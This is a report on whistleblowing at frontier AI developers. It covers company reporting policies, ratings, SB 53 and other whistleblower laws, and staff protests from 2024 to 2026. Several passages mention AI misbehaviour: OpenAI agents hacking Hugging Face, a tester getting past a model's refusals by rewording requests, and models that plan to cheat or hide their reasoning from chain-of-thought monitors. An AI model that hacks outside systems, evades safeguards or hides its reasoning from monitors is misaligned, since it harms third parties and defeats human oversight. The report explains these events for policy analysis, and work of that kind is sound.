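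AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that company lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower". AIWI also notes that OpenAI has not promised not to claim attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep communications with its lawyers out of court. If the researcher later sued for retaliation, she might be unable to see what the company's lawyers had written about her report.

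The centre advises people to generally avoid internal channels. Two figures in AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) seem to support this. In 2021, 75% of successful whistleblowers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, had first reported internally. Of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented, 95% involved people who had reported internally.

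Most whistleblowers report internally first, so it is less alarming that 95% of those who suffered retaliation had done so. If 75 of 100 whistleblowers reported internally and 20 of the 100 suffered retaliation, the 95% figure would mean that 19 of the 75 internal reporters suffered it (25%), compared with one of the other 25 (4%). That is a sixfold difference, but the 75% and 95% figures come from different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different. Some of the gap exists because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

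A researcher at an AI developer may not be able to stay anonymous by reporting outside the company, since a regulator's questions about an unusual test could point to her. AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. This seems wise, though it would take up some of her nine days.

Companies could also have someone other than management check how investigators handle reports. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and found few such checks. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

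### Anthropic's policy on breaches

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, the policy is for employees and board members, though it also seems to cover research partners. NAVEX, an outside company, provides the tool for anonymous reports, which go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer himself. Anthropic says the law protects employees from retaliation for raising such concerns internally, but AIWI wanted to clarify the legal basis for this statement.

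Sending reports to the officer has a clear advantage, because he understands the safety rules and has the authority to act quickly on a breach. But under the 2025 rules he was also one of the two executives who approved launches, so an employee might have to tell him that a launch he had approved broke the rules. The president is also an executive, and the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic no points for a separate channel for reports about senior executives, such as a direct line to a board committee.

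Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, adding reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option should help employees who aren't sure what they have seen and don't want to accuse a colleague by mistake.

The policy would not help the researcher much, because she has no breach to report. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of the company's services, and a forum for suggesting improvements. It describes only the channel for breaches as anonymous. Anthropic also has an internal whistleblowing policy that covers violations of the law, company policies and its standards more generally. That policy might cover her concern, but outsiders cannot read it.

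A channel for reporting breaches also covers only the commitments a company has made. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the goals in the company's safety roadmaps as "not hard commitments" and says the company cannot commit unilaterally to following its own recommendations for the whole industry. An employee who sees Anthropic miss a roadmap goal may therefore have nothing to report as a breach. The company has a reasonable argument for softer goals, since it can set more ambitious ones if missing them isn't a violation, but replacing a commitment with a goal reduces what employees can report as a breach.

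Vague promises have the same effect. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. The commitments were often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. Employees know more, but they would also struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to do something "as appropriate".

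Anthropic's security plans could also weaken the anonymity that its reporting tool offers. As AI takes over more of its research, the company plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders". This would help the company catch a thief, but the logs could also record which files a worried employee opened while gathering evidence for a report.

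### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish

As of 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index, Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. In the institute's late-2025 survey, the company presented this code as its public policy and mentioned several internal policies. It also said that its confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses could restrict public disclosures about AI risks, but not reports to colleagues or regulators.

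Meta gives its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy to the people the policy covers and publishes only a summary in its code of conduct. It told the institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and specific, substantial dangers to the public from catastrophic risks. Employees could report anonymously, and all reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. As at Anthropic, some of these people might have to judge complaints about their own decisions.

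xAI has no public policy and did not answer the 2026 survey. In late 2025 it told the institute that its internal policy explicitly covered violations of laws and regulations, but it did not select breaches of its own safety framework or dangers that break no rule. The policy set no deadlines and named no specific forms of retaliation. The company accepted anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity.

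| Developer | What outsiders can read | Institute's score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct, harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | 1.0 |

### How much the ratings reveal

Each score is the average of 29 items in five areas. The scores assess policies on paper and rely partly on companies' own survey answers, so Google could score higher than OpenAI without publishing a whistleblowing policy. AIWI cites a separate evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that put Google in the bottom three.

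The differences between the top three are too small to mean much. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, but OpenAI's policy sets those deadlines only for reports of misconduct. Without those points, its score would fall from 5.4 to 4.6. The institute also gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, which the Integrity Line explicitly offers. Full marks there would raise the score from 5.4 to 5.6.

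A company's scores for its policies can also be a poor guide to how it treats its critics. Meta received full marks for listing prohibited forms of retaliation. But it obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company, from promoting her book or disparaging Meta. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that she signed when she left, but current employees may still learn more about how it treats critics from her case than from its list.

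AIWI examined OpenAI's policy in more depth and called it the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. AIWI had made 13 recommendations about the previous three-page version. In a preliminary assessment, it found that the new 13-page version wholly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It praised the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns and the new deadlines, but did not mention that the deadlines apply to misconduct. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when AIWI sent its comments, so AIWI may not have caused the changes.

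AIWI's main remaining objections concern who controls the process and what an employee can do if it fails:

- OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is of the legal department, HR and executives.
- It does not establish that employees could enforce its promises against retaliation in court, beyond what the law already guarantees.
- Someone who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right to appeal, for example to the board's safety committee.
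- Only the appendix for the European Union requires the reporter's consent before the company reveals her identity beyond authorised staff.
- OpenAI publishes nothing about how it monitors the system or how well the system works.

AIWI acknowledges that some of these protections may exist in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report has to rely on what the company has told her. AIWI also notes that OpenAI does not explicitly promise the monthly updates that California's SB 53 requires during some investigations. An appeal would probably help the researcher most, because a reviewer could close her case after finding only that the right people were involved. On appeal, she could ask a director whether those people had seen her results.

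### Do companies with more reports do better?

Some evidence from other industries suggests that reporting lines prevent legal trouble. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study that analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than a thousand listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

The reports may have prevented the lawsuits. If an employee tells her company about a faulty product in March, it can fix the product before customers sue in October. But well-run companies may also get more reports because staff trust them, and face fewer lawsuits because they are well run. If so, introducing a hotline at a badly run company would achieve little.

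Another bias works in the opposite direction. More wrongdoing gives employees more to report and outsiders more to sue over, so reports and lawsuits should rise together. The study instead found that more reports went with fewer lawsuits, which suggests that something outweighs this bias, either the reports themselves or the management that encourages them. At the very least, executives shouldn't assume that a rise in reports means the company is getting worse.

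AIWI also cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies. Of those that had lost money through misconduct, a third said their whistleblowing channels had uncovered more than 80% of the damage. Companies can only count the damage they have found, so the true share may be much lower.

Neither study is about dangers like the one the researcher found, which may not involve breaking the law. Misconduct is also easier to confirm. An investigator can use bank records to establish whether someone stole money, but she can't use them to judge whether a set of safety tests is good enough.

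### Holding a report until someone else makes one

Even a well-run reporting line is hard for the first person who uses it. She doesn't know whether anyone shares her concern, and if nobody does, she faces the consequences alone. An information escrow can help by holding her report, unseen by the company, until somebody else reports the same thing, and then releasing both together.

Suppose the researcher has four colleagues who tested the same model, and each has a 30% chance of having found the same flaw and deposited a report. There is then a 76% chance that at least one of them has done so, in which case her report will be released. If none of them has, her managers never learn that she wrote one, so she doesn't risk being the only person to raise the concern.

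Escrow can also make the reports more convincing, because each person writes her report before she knows about the other's. Say there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw. A tester reports the flaw 50% of the time if it exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't. One report raises the chance of a flaw to 36%, and a second, independent one raises it to 74%. If the second tester had only repeated what the first told her, her report would have added nothing.

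A true report could stay in escrow forever, because often only one person reports a problem, as in the Bangladeshi garment factories. The escrow could let a reporter set a date, such as three days before the launch, on which it releases her report even if no one else has come forward. She would lose the protection of reporting alongside others, but could decide for herself when the danger justified that.

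Safety reports are also harder to match than reports of harassment, where two people can name the same supervisor. One tester may write about "patient rewording" and another about "long conversations", and someone has to recognise that they mean the same flaw. That person must understand the technology, and staff must trust them to keep reports private, which probably means using an outside organisation. The company would then have to let that organisation read confidential test results.

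OpenAI's policy does not offer an escrow. AIWI's Third Opinion service helps with part of the problem by letting an insider anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. If the experts recognise a problem, the insider can report it with more confidence, but may still have to do so alone.

### Missing numbers

Employees would find it easier to trust a reporting line if they knew what had happened to people who used it before. No frontier developer appears to publish regular figures on how many reports it receives, what it does about them or how many reporters suffer retaliation. All nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work. The institute also gives a zero when it has no information, so some companies may collect such figures privately.

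Among AI developers, Anthropic has come closest to publishing information about how its internal reporting system is used. According to AIWI, it once shared such information informally in a review with METR. Its published policy commits it to monitoring compliance and to internal and external reviews, but not to publishing the results.

Companies outside AI fairly often publish statistics about their whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% did so, mostly in their annual reports. AI developers can't easily object that these numbers would reveal how their models work.

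Companies could object that if there are only a few reports, as at the nuclear regulator, colleagues might guess who made them. A company could avoid this by combining several years of reports or by grouping safety reports with other kinds, though the second option would hide how many were about safety.

Readers would learn little from the number of reports alone. The number would be more useful if companies also published the share of reports that led to a change, the share of reporters who were still at the company a year later, and the results of an anonymous staff survey. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A total of three reports would be fairly reassuring if 90% of staff agreed, but if only 30% did, it would be a reason to ask what the other employees had seen.

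## What the law requires and protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. The law may protect a researcher's job if she tells a regulator that her company lied to investors, but it may not if she reports that someone could use a model to learn how to make a nerve agent, because releasing a dangerous model is often legal.

### The American starting point

Private-sector employment in the United States is usually "at will", meaning that employers can dismiss staff at any time for any reason that no law or contract forbids. Whistleblower laws forbid dismissing staff for some kinds of reports, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that no single federal law protects all workers. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even a lawful one, but only reports by government employees.

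Protection can also depend on whom an employee tells. The US Dodd-Frank Act bars retaliation against people who report breaches of securities law. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that this protection does not cover people who have reported only inside their company and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who thinks her company is misleading investors about safety therefore has a legal reason to go to the Commission before using the company's own channel.

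Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects internal reporters more broadly. It covers employees in every industry who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need only "reasonable cause to believe" that a violation occurred, so they are protected even if they are honestly mistaken. The section applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for safety testers. It does not protect employees who report a danger that they have no reason to believe violates a law.

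Some workers in other fields already have legal protection when they report dangers. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, cite a federal railway law that protects good-faith reports of hazardous conditions and an Illinois law that covers reports of substantial and specific dangers. They urge California to consider similar protections for AI.

### California's SB 53

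The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, protects some reports of dangers that don't break any law. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The new protection is for a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harmful thefts of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. A company may not punish a covered employee for reporting either of two things:

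- that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk
- that it has broken SB 53's safety and transparency rules, for example by failing to report a critical safety incident.

A covered employee can report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it.

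A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

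Large developers must also give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report these problems anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the quarterly reports as the channel's most important feature. They make it harder for a manager to keep a complaint from the board. But the law doesn't define a reasonable process, so the person running it might be a company lawyer or an executive whom employees want to report. The law also doesn't explicitly prohibit the company from trying to find out who filed an anonymous report, which would be easiest if only the safety team could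 use the channel.

### Two employees with something to report

Suppose an engineer who builds training software learns that the safety team skipped a test. If her company is a large developer and promised that test in its published safety framework, it has broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Section 1102.5 then protects her like any other employee, even though she isn't responsible for safety.

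If the framework never mentioned the test, she may have no violation to report. She would then be protected for reporting the danger itself only if she were a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition of a covered employee could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks, and that the courts may have to decide. Until they do, an engineer deciding whether to report would have to guess whether she is covered.

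The researcher who got past a model's refusals by rewording her requests is probably a covered employee, since testing for danger is her job. Whether the danger qualifies depends on what the model did. If it gave her expert-level instructions for a biological weapon, the danger probably qualifies, unless similar instructions are already public. If it helped her break into a hospital's computers, the danger probably doesn't qualify, even if such an attack could kill many patients, because a person was directing the model.

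| What the employee reports | Researcher on the safety team | Engineer outside it |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer skipped a test that its framework promised | Protected | Protected |
| The model could help someone make a weapon that kills hundreds, but no rule was broken | Probably protected | Uncertain |
| The model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, but no rule was broken | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

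The threshold of 50 people makes this even harder. Thirty separate poisonings that each killed four people would kill 120 in total, but none would meet the threshold on its own. The Institute for Law & AI worries that employees will keep quiet because they can't estimate such numbers for a new technology. New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person, so the researcher might be safer reporting the same flaw from an office there.

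California law may protect her in another way. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. If the company claims that its safeguards reliably stop users from getting help with weapons, and she has shown that they don't, she could report the claim as a violation. The company could reply that it made the claim reasonably and in good faith, but that would be harder to argue if she had already sent executives her results and they had ignored them.

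None of this gets her a quick answer before a launch in nine days. Her first monthly update might arrive three weeks after the launch. If directors see reports once a quarter, on a date unrelated to the launch, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing hers in time.

### Proving retaliation

If the researcher's manager gives her a poor review after she reports the flaw, SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. She only has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the review. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have given her the same review anyway, for legitimate reasons.

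A court can also issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from reporting. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

The fines are a much weaker protection. California's Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 for a violation of the whistleblower protections, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. For a company of this size, the main deterrent to retaliation is probably the risk of damages and bad publicity from an employee's lawsuit.

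An employee can use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause to believe it. If someone leaks her name, her employer retaliates, and a court finds that she was sincere but lacked reasonable cause, she has no claim under this part of the law, even though she used the channel correctly.

SB 53 also bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. It doesn't explicitly protect reports to journalists or the public, even when the danger is imminent. It might therefore have done little for Daniel Kokotajlo, who wanted to be free to warn the public.

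### Reporting in the European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), employees whose contracts fall under EU law would have enforceable protection from August 2026. A researcher in Paris could then have rights that her colleague in San Francisco lacks, even if they test the same model.

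This protection also depends on a breach, but more conduct counts as a breach under the AI Act. The Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models, and a Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. The code requires developers to manage risks from cyber offence in general, while SB 53 covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a company ignored evidence that its model could help people launch cyberattacks on hospitals, an employee in the EU would have a better case that the company had broken the rules.

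OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the relevant chapter of the code, while Meta declined and has to show that it complies in some other way. The signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks on reasonable grounds. This promise applies even if there has been no breach, and it expressly rules out dismissal, negative evaluations and hostile work environments. The signatories also agree to let staff challenge decisions about risk internally. It is less clear whether an employee could enforce these promises in court.

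The European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, has an online tool that whistleblowers can use to contact it. An employee in California could send it a report, but doing so would not bring her employment contract under EU law.

The directive also protects a whistleblower's family members, but SB 53 does not. This could matter in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI, because an employee who is willing to risk her own job may still stay silent to protect her husband's.

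### The federal bill

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not the danger is illegal. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so it could cover an employee who reports that a model might kill ten people.

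Sayidali and colleagues think courts would interpret this standard sensibly, because judges have applied it to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. They also praise the bill for protecting internal and external reports, and for barring contracts that force employees to take future disputes to private arbitration, where the public can't follow them.

The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill also covers former employees and independent contractors, and would allow six years to file a claim. Sayidali and colleagues, however, describe only a later version as covering contractors. Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

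The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has support from both parties but was still pending in early November 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill. In late September, Grassley, the bill's main sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's may have been one of them, although he is a Republican.

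Some supporters also want a stronger bill. AIWI's requests include protection for visa holders and the 90-day presumption of retaliation described earlier. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the current proposals don't yet address all the pressures on people in this industry. For example, a company could leave a whistleblower out of its next share sale. Unless the law clearly treats this as retaliation, she might have to spend years in court proving it.

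Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. They will have at least one new ally in Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator and won a seat in the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists AI whistleblower protections among his proposals.

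### Could federal law displace California's?

Federal law can override state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where it does. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors and lawmakers from both parties objected, and that Florida's Republican governor argued that an executive order can't block states from legislating.

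Congress could do so more directly through the FRONTIER Act, a broad bill on the safety of advanced models. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it in November to override only state AI laws that are less strict than the bill, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

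Even that rule could cause trouble for whistleblowers, because "less strict" is hard to apply to a law that is stronger in some respects than in others. SB 53 requires monthly updates but sets a very high threshold for danger. If a federal law had a lower threshold and no monthly updates, a court might have to compare the two provision by provision, and employees wouldn't know which rules protected them until it decided.

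### Secrets, mistakes and malice

There are good reasons to limit whistleblower protection. A convincing safety report may include the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and a newspaper that printed them would show readers how to misuse the model. A report may also reveal training methods that competitors or foreign governments would like to copy.

SB 53 protects employees' reports only when they are made to certain recipients. It exempts the reports from California's public records law and directs officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing a report to another part of government. From 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed, but the public will see only totals. The summary will not show how many reports employees made only inside their companies.

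Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure government hotline or office for AI reports, with clear procedures for handling them. Companies would have less reason to fear leaks, and employees could be more confident that someone competent would read their reports. Covered employees in California can already use the state's general whistleblower hotline, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not require the attorney general's channel to be anonymous or confidential.

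Mistaken reports take up time that a safety team could spend on real dangers, and may delay a useful product. Protecting only people who turn out to be right would avoid some of this harm, but it would also deter people from reporting the first ambiguous signs of a problem. Requiring reasonable cause is a sensible compromise. It protects a researcher whose careful test misled her, and in principle it excludes someone who invents a danger to take revenge on a manager.

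In practice, a malicious report can be expensive to answer. A company that wants to dismiss a poor performer who has just filed a report may have to prove that it would have dismissed him without the report. This should be possible if his manager recorded the problems months earlier, but if she left them unrecorded out of kindness, the company may keep him on to avoid a lawsuit.

The best argument for protecting only safety staff when they report dangers that break no law is also that mistaken reports can do harm, and safety staff are usually better at judging such dangers. But the reasonable-cause test already filters out poorly founded reports, and an engineer may see a danger that the safety team has missed. Leaving out contractors is even harder to defend. The California Legislature removed them from SB 53's protections before passing the bill. AI developers often use contractors to find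 flaws in their models by attacking them, so a contractor who finds a flaw may have less protection than an employee who reads about it.

Bullock and Arnold warned that if employees could report a danger only when it violated company policy, companies would have a reason to write weaker policies. Limiting legal protection to such reports creates the same incentive. SB 53 avoids this problem for covered employees who report a catastrophic risk. For all other reports, companies still have that incentive, and the prospect of a fine for breaking a published framework strengthens it.

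### What a law can compel

A law can require a company to set up an anonymous reporting channel, respond to the people who use it and show their reports to the board. It can also make the company liable for punishing people who report. These rules mostly help people raise concerns and help those concerns reach decision-makers.

The law has much less control over how leadership responds. SB 53 requires a large developer to tell the researcher what it has done about her report, but the developer appears to be free to do nothing and tell her so. Directors could read her full report, disagree with it and approve the launch. A rule that required them to agree would give every covered employee a veto, and even a rule that required them to explain their decision could not make them take her evidence seriously.

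Reporting a danger to state officials may not help the employee either, because they, like her own executives, could believe her and still do nothing. If the danger breaks no law, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, and the state's Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make a company change course.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could still decide that a researcher who reported such a risk was wrong. But the developer's executives would know that someone outside the company could stop the launch, which might give them a reason to read the researcher's report before the secretary does.

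## When staff at AI developers spoke up, 2024 to 2026

In the best-documented cases at AI developers, staff took their concerns to the public, a journalist or a private safety group, although American law gives staff little protection for doing so. Outsiders know much more about what these employees said than about what executives did in response.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, soon after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Some of them withheld their names. In the letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted in full, they asked AI companies for four promises:

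- not to use contracts or financial threats to stop people criticising a company over risks
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

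The signatories wanted to be able to object safely if they ever thought it necessary to delay a model, though they were not asking for a delay at the time. Their last request is the hardest for a company to grant, because employees would judge for themselves whether the other channels had failed, and the company could never make the disclosed information secret again.

OpenAI replied publicly to the letter. A spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and the company pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board's Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI had set up both before the letter appeared, so it was defending its existing channels and made no new concessions.

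OpenAI had already said it would release former employees from their promises not to criticise it. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who signed the letter, credited the company for this but said staff might still fear that it would fire them and sue them for damages, as The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports. By January 2026 OpenAI was promising to protect staff who raised concerns in good faith through the channels it listed, but the signatories had wanted protection for people who go outside those channels when they fail.

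### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that work on their own for long periods, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Staff at the leading AI companies then signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging governments to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could keep up.

Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI who helped popularise the word "pacing", described the letter as a petition to the US government. In a post that thezvi quotes, she said it had 1,386 signatures, including her own.

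There was a practical reason to ask a government. Companies feared that agreeing among themselves to pause might break competition law, according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. An executive who privately agreed with the whole letter could therefore still have felt unable to act on it alone.

Wang guessed that the signatories made up about 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier developers, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees. The percentage depends heavily on which employees are counted. Counting only researchers could make it much higher, while counting every salesperson and accountant at a company like Google would make it tiny.

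Even the exact percentage of employees who signed would be a poor measure of how many want a slowdown. Suppose two companies each employ 1,000 people. At one, 100 people want a slowdown and all of them sign. At the other, 600 want one, but only 100 sign, because the rest fear for their careers, dislike the wording or never see the letter. A survey would at least ask the 900 people at each company who didn't sign.

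Signatures can also overstate concern. Someone with mild doubts may sign because her whole team has, or because she likes the colleague who asked her. The rise from thirteen signatures in 2024 to 1,386 in 2026 does not show that concern grew a hundredfold, because the two letters contained different requests and signing is safer when many colleagues also sign.

The letter showed that the worry extended well beyond a few people. Its effect is less clear. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed the idea of pacing, but only in September, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned.

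### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and posted his reasons on social media, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". He said in an interview that his worry had mostly built gradually and "eventually it kind of snapped". An outside report on the Hugging Face hack was one thing that had alarmed him.

Coxon's opinion did not surprise his colleagues. According to The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called this a good thing. The article draws on interviews with a dozen employees at several companies, which is enough to show that such conversations took place but not how many of Anthropic's staff agreed with Coxon.

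Others soon spoke publicly. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote the same day that he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch, a Google DeepMind employee, wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

This looks like the threshold model, in which each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. Members of the group chat already knew they agreed with each other, but Coxon may have changed their estimate of what would happen to someone who said so in public. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist. Coxon's post attracted a worldwide audience, including members of Congress, who took it seriously.

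Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a project to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. She suggested that people wondering whether to leave should also ask how to use their leverage if they stayed. This is close to Hirschman's point that a credible threat to leave can strengthen voice. A company would struggle to replace fifty researchers at once, even if it might easily replace one who threatened to resign alone.

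Some workers urged executives directly to pause development. That week Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff at a meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people who attended. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

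The essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned, and he may have affected the timing. But the executives had other reasons to act, including the hacks, the July letter and pressure from politicians, and Amodei had called for regulation before. Altman's offer also did not commit OpenAI to anything until its rivals slowed down too.

Anthropic's pledge to admit outside evaluators was more concrete, because the company could keep it without waiting for anyone else. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, but within three weeks OpenAI had dismissed three employees, including two of those who had worked most closely with outside evaluators.

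### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety at OpenAI. In 2025, before joining the company, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Wang was a co-author. If a model plans to cheat, it may write down the plan, and someone reading the chain of thought can catch it. The paper argued that developers should preserve the ability to monitor models this way.

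By the summer of 2026, some people in the industry were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

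Balesni and some colleagues then wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and got permission before sending Greenblatt a version without company secrets. If this is right, people with the power to act on his concern heard it weeks before his dismissal.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran the investigation and hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

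On 1 September the news site The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 1 October.

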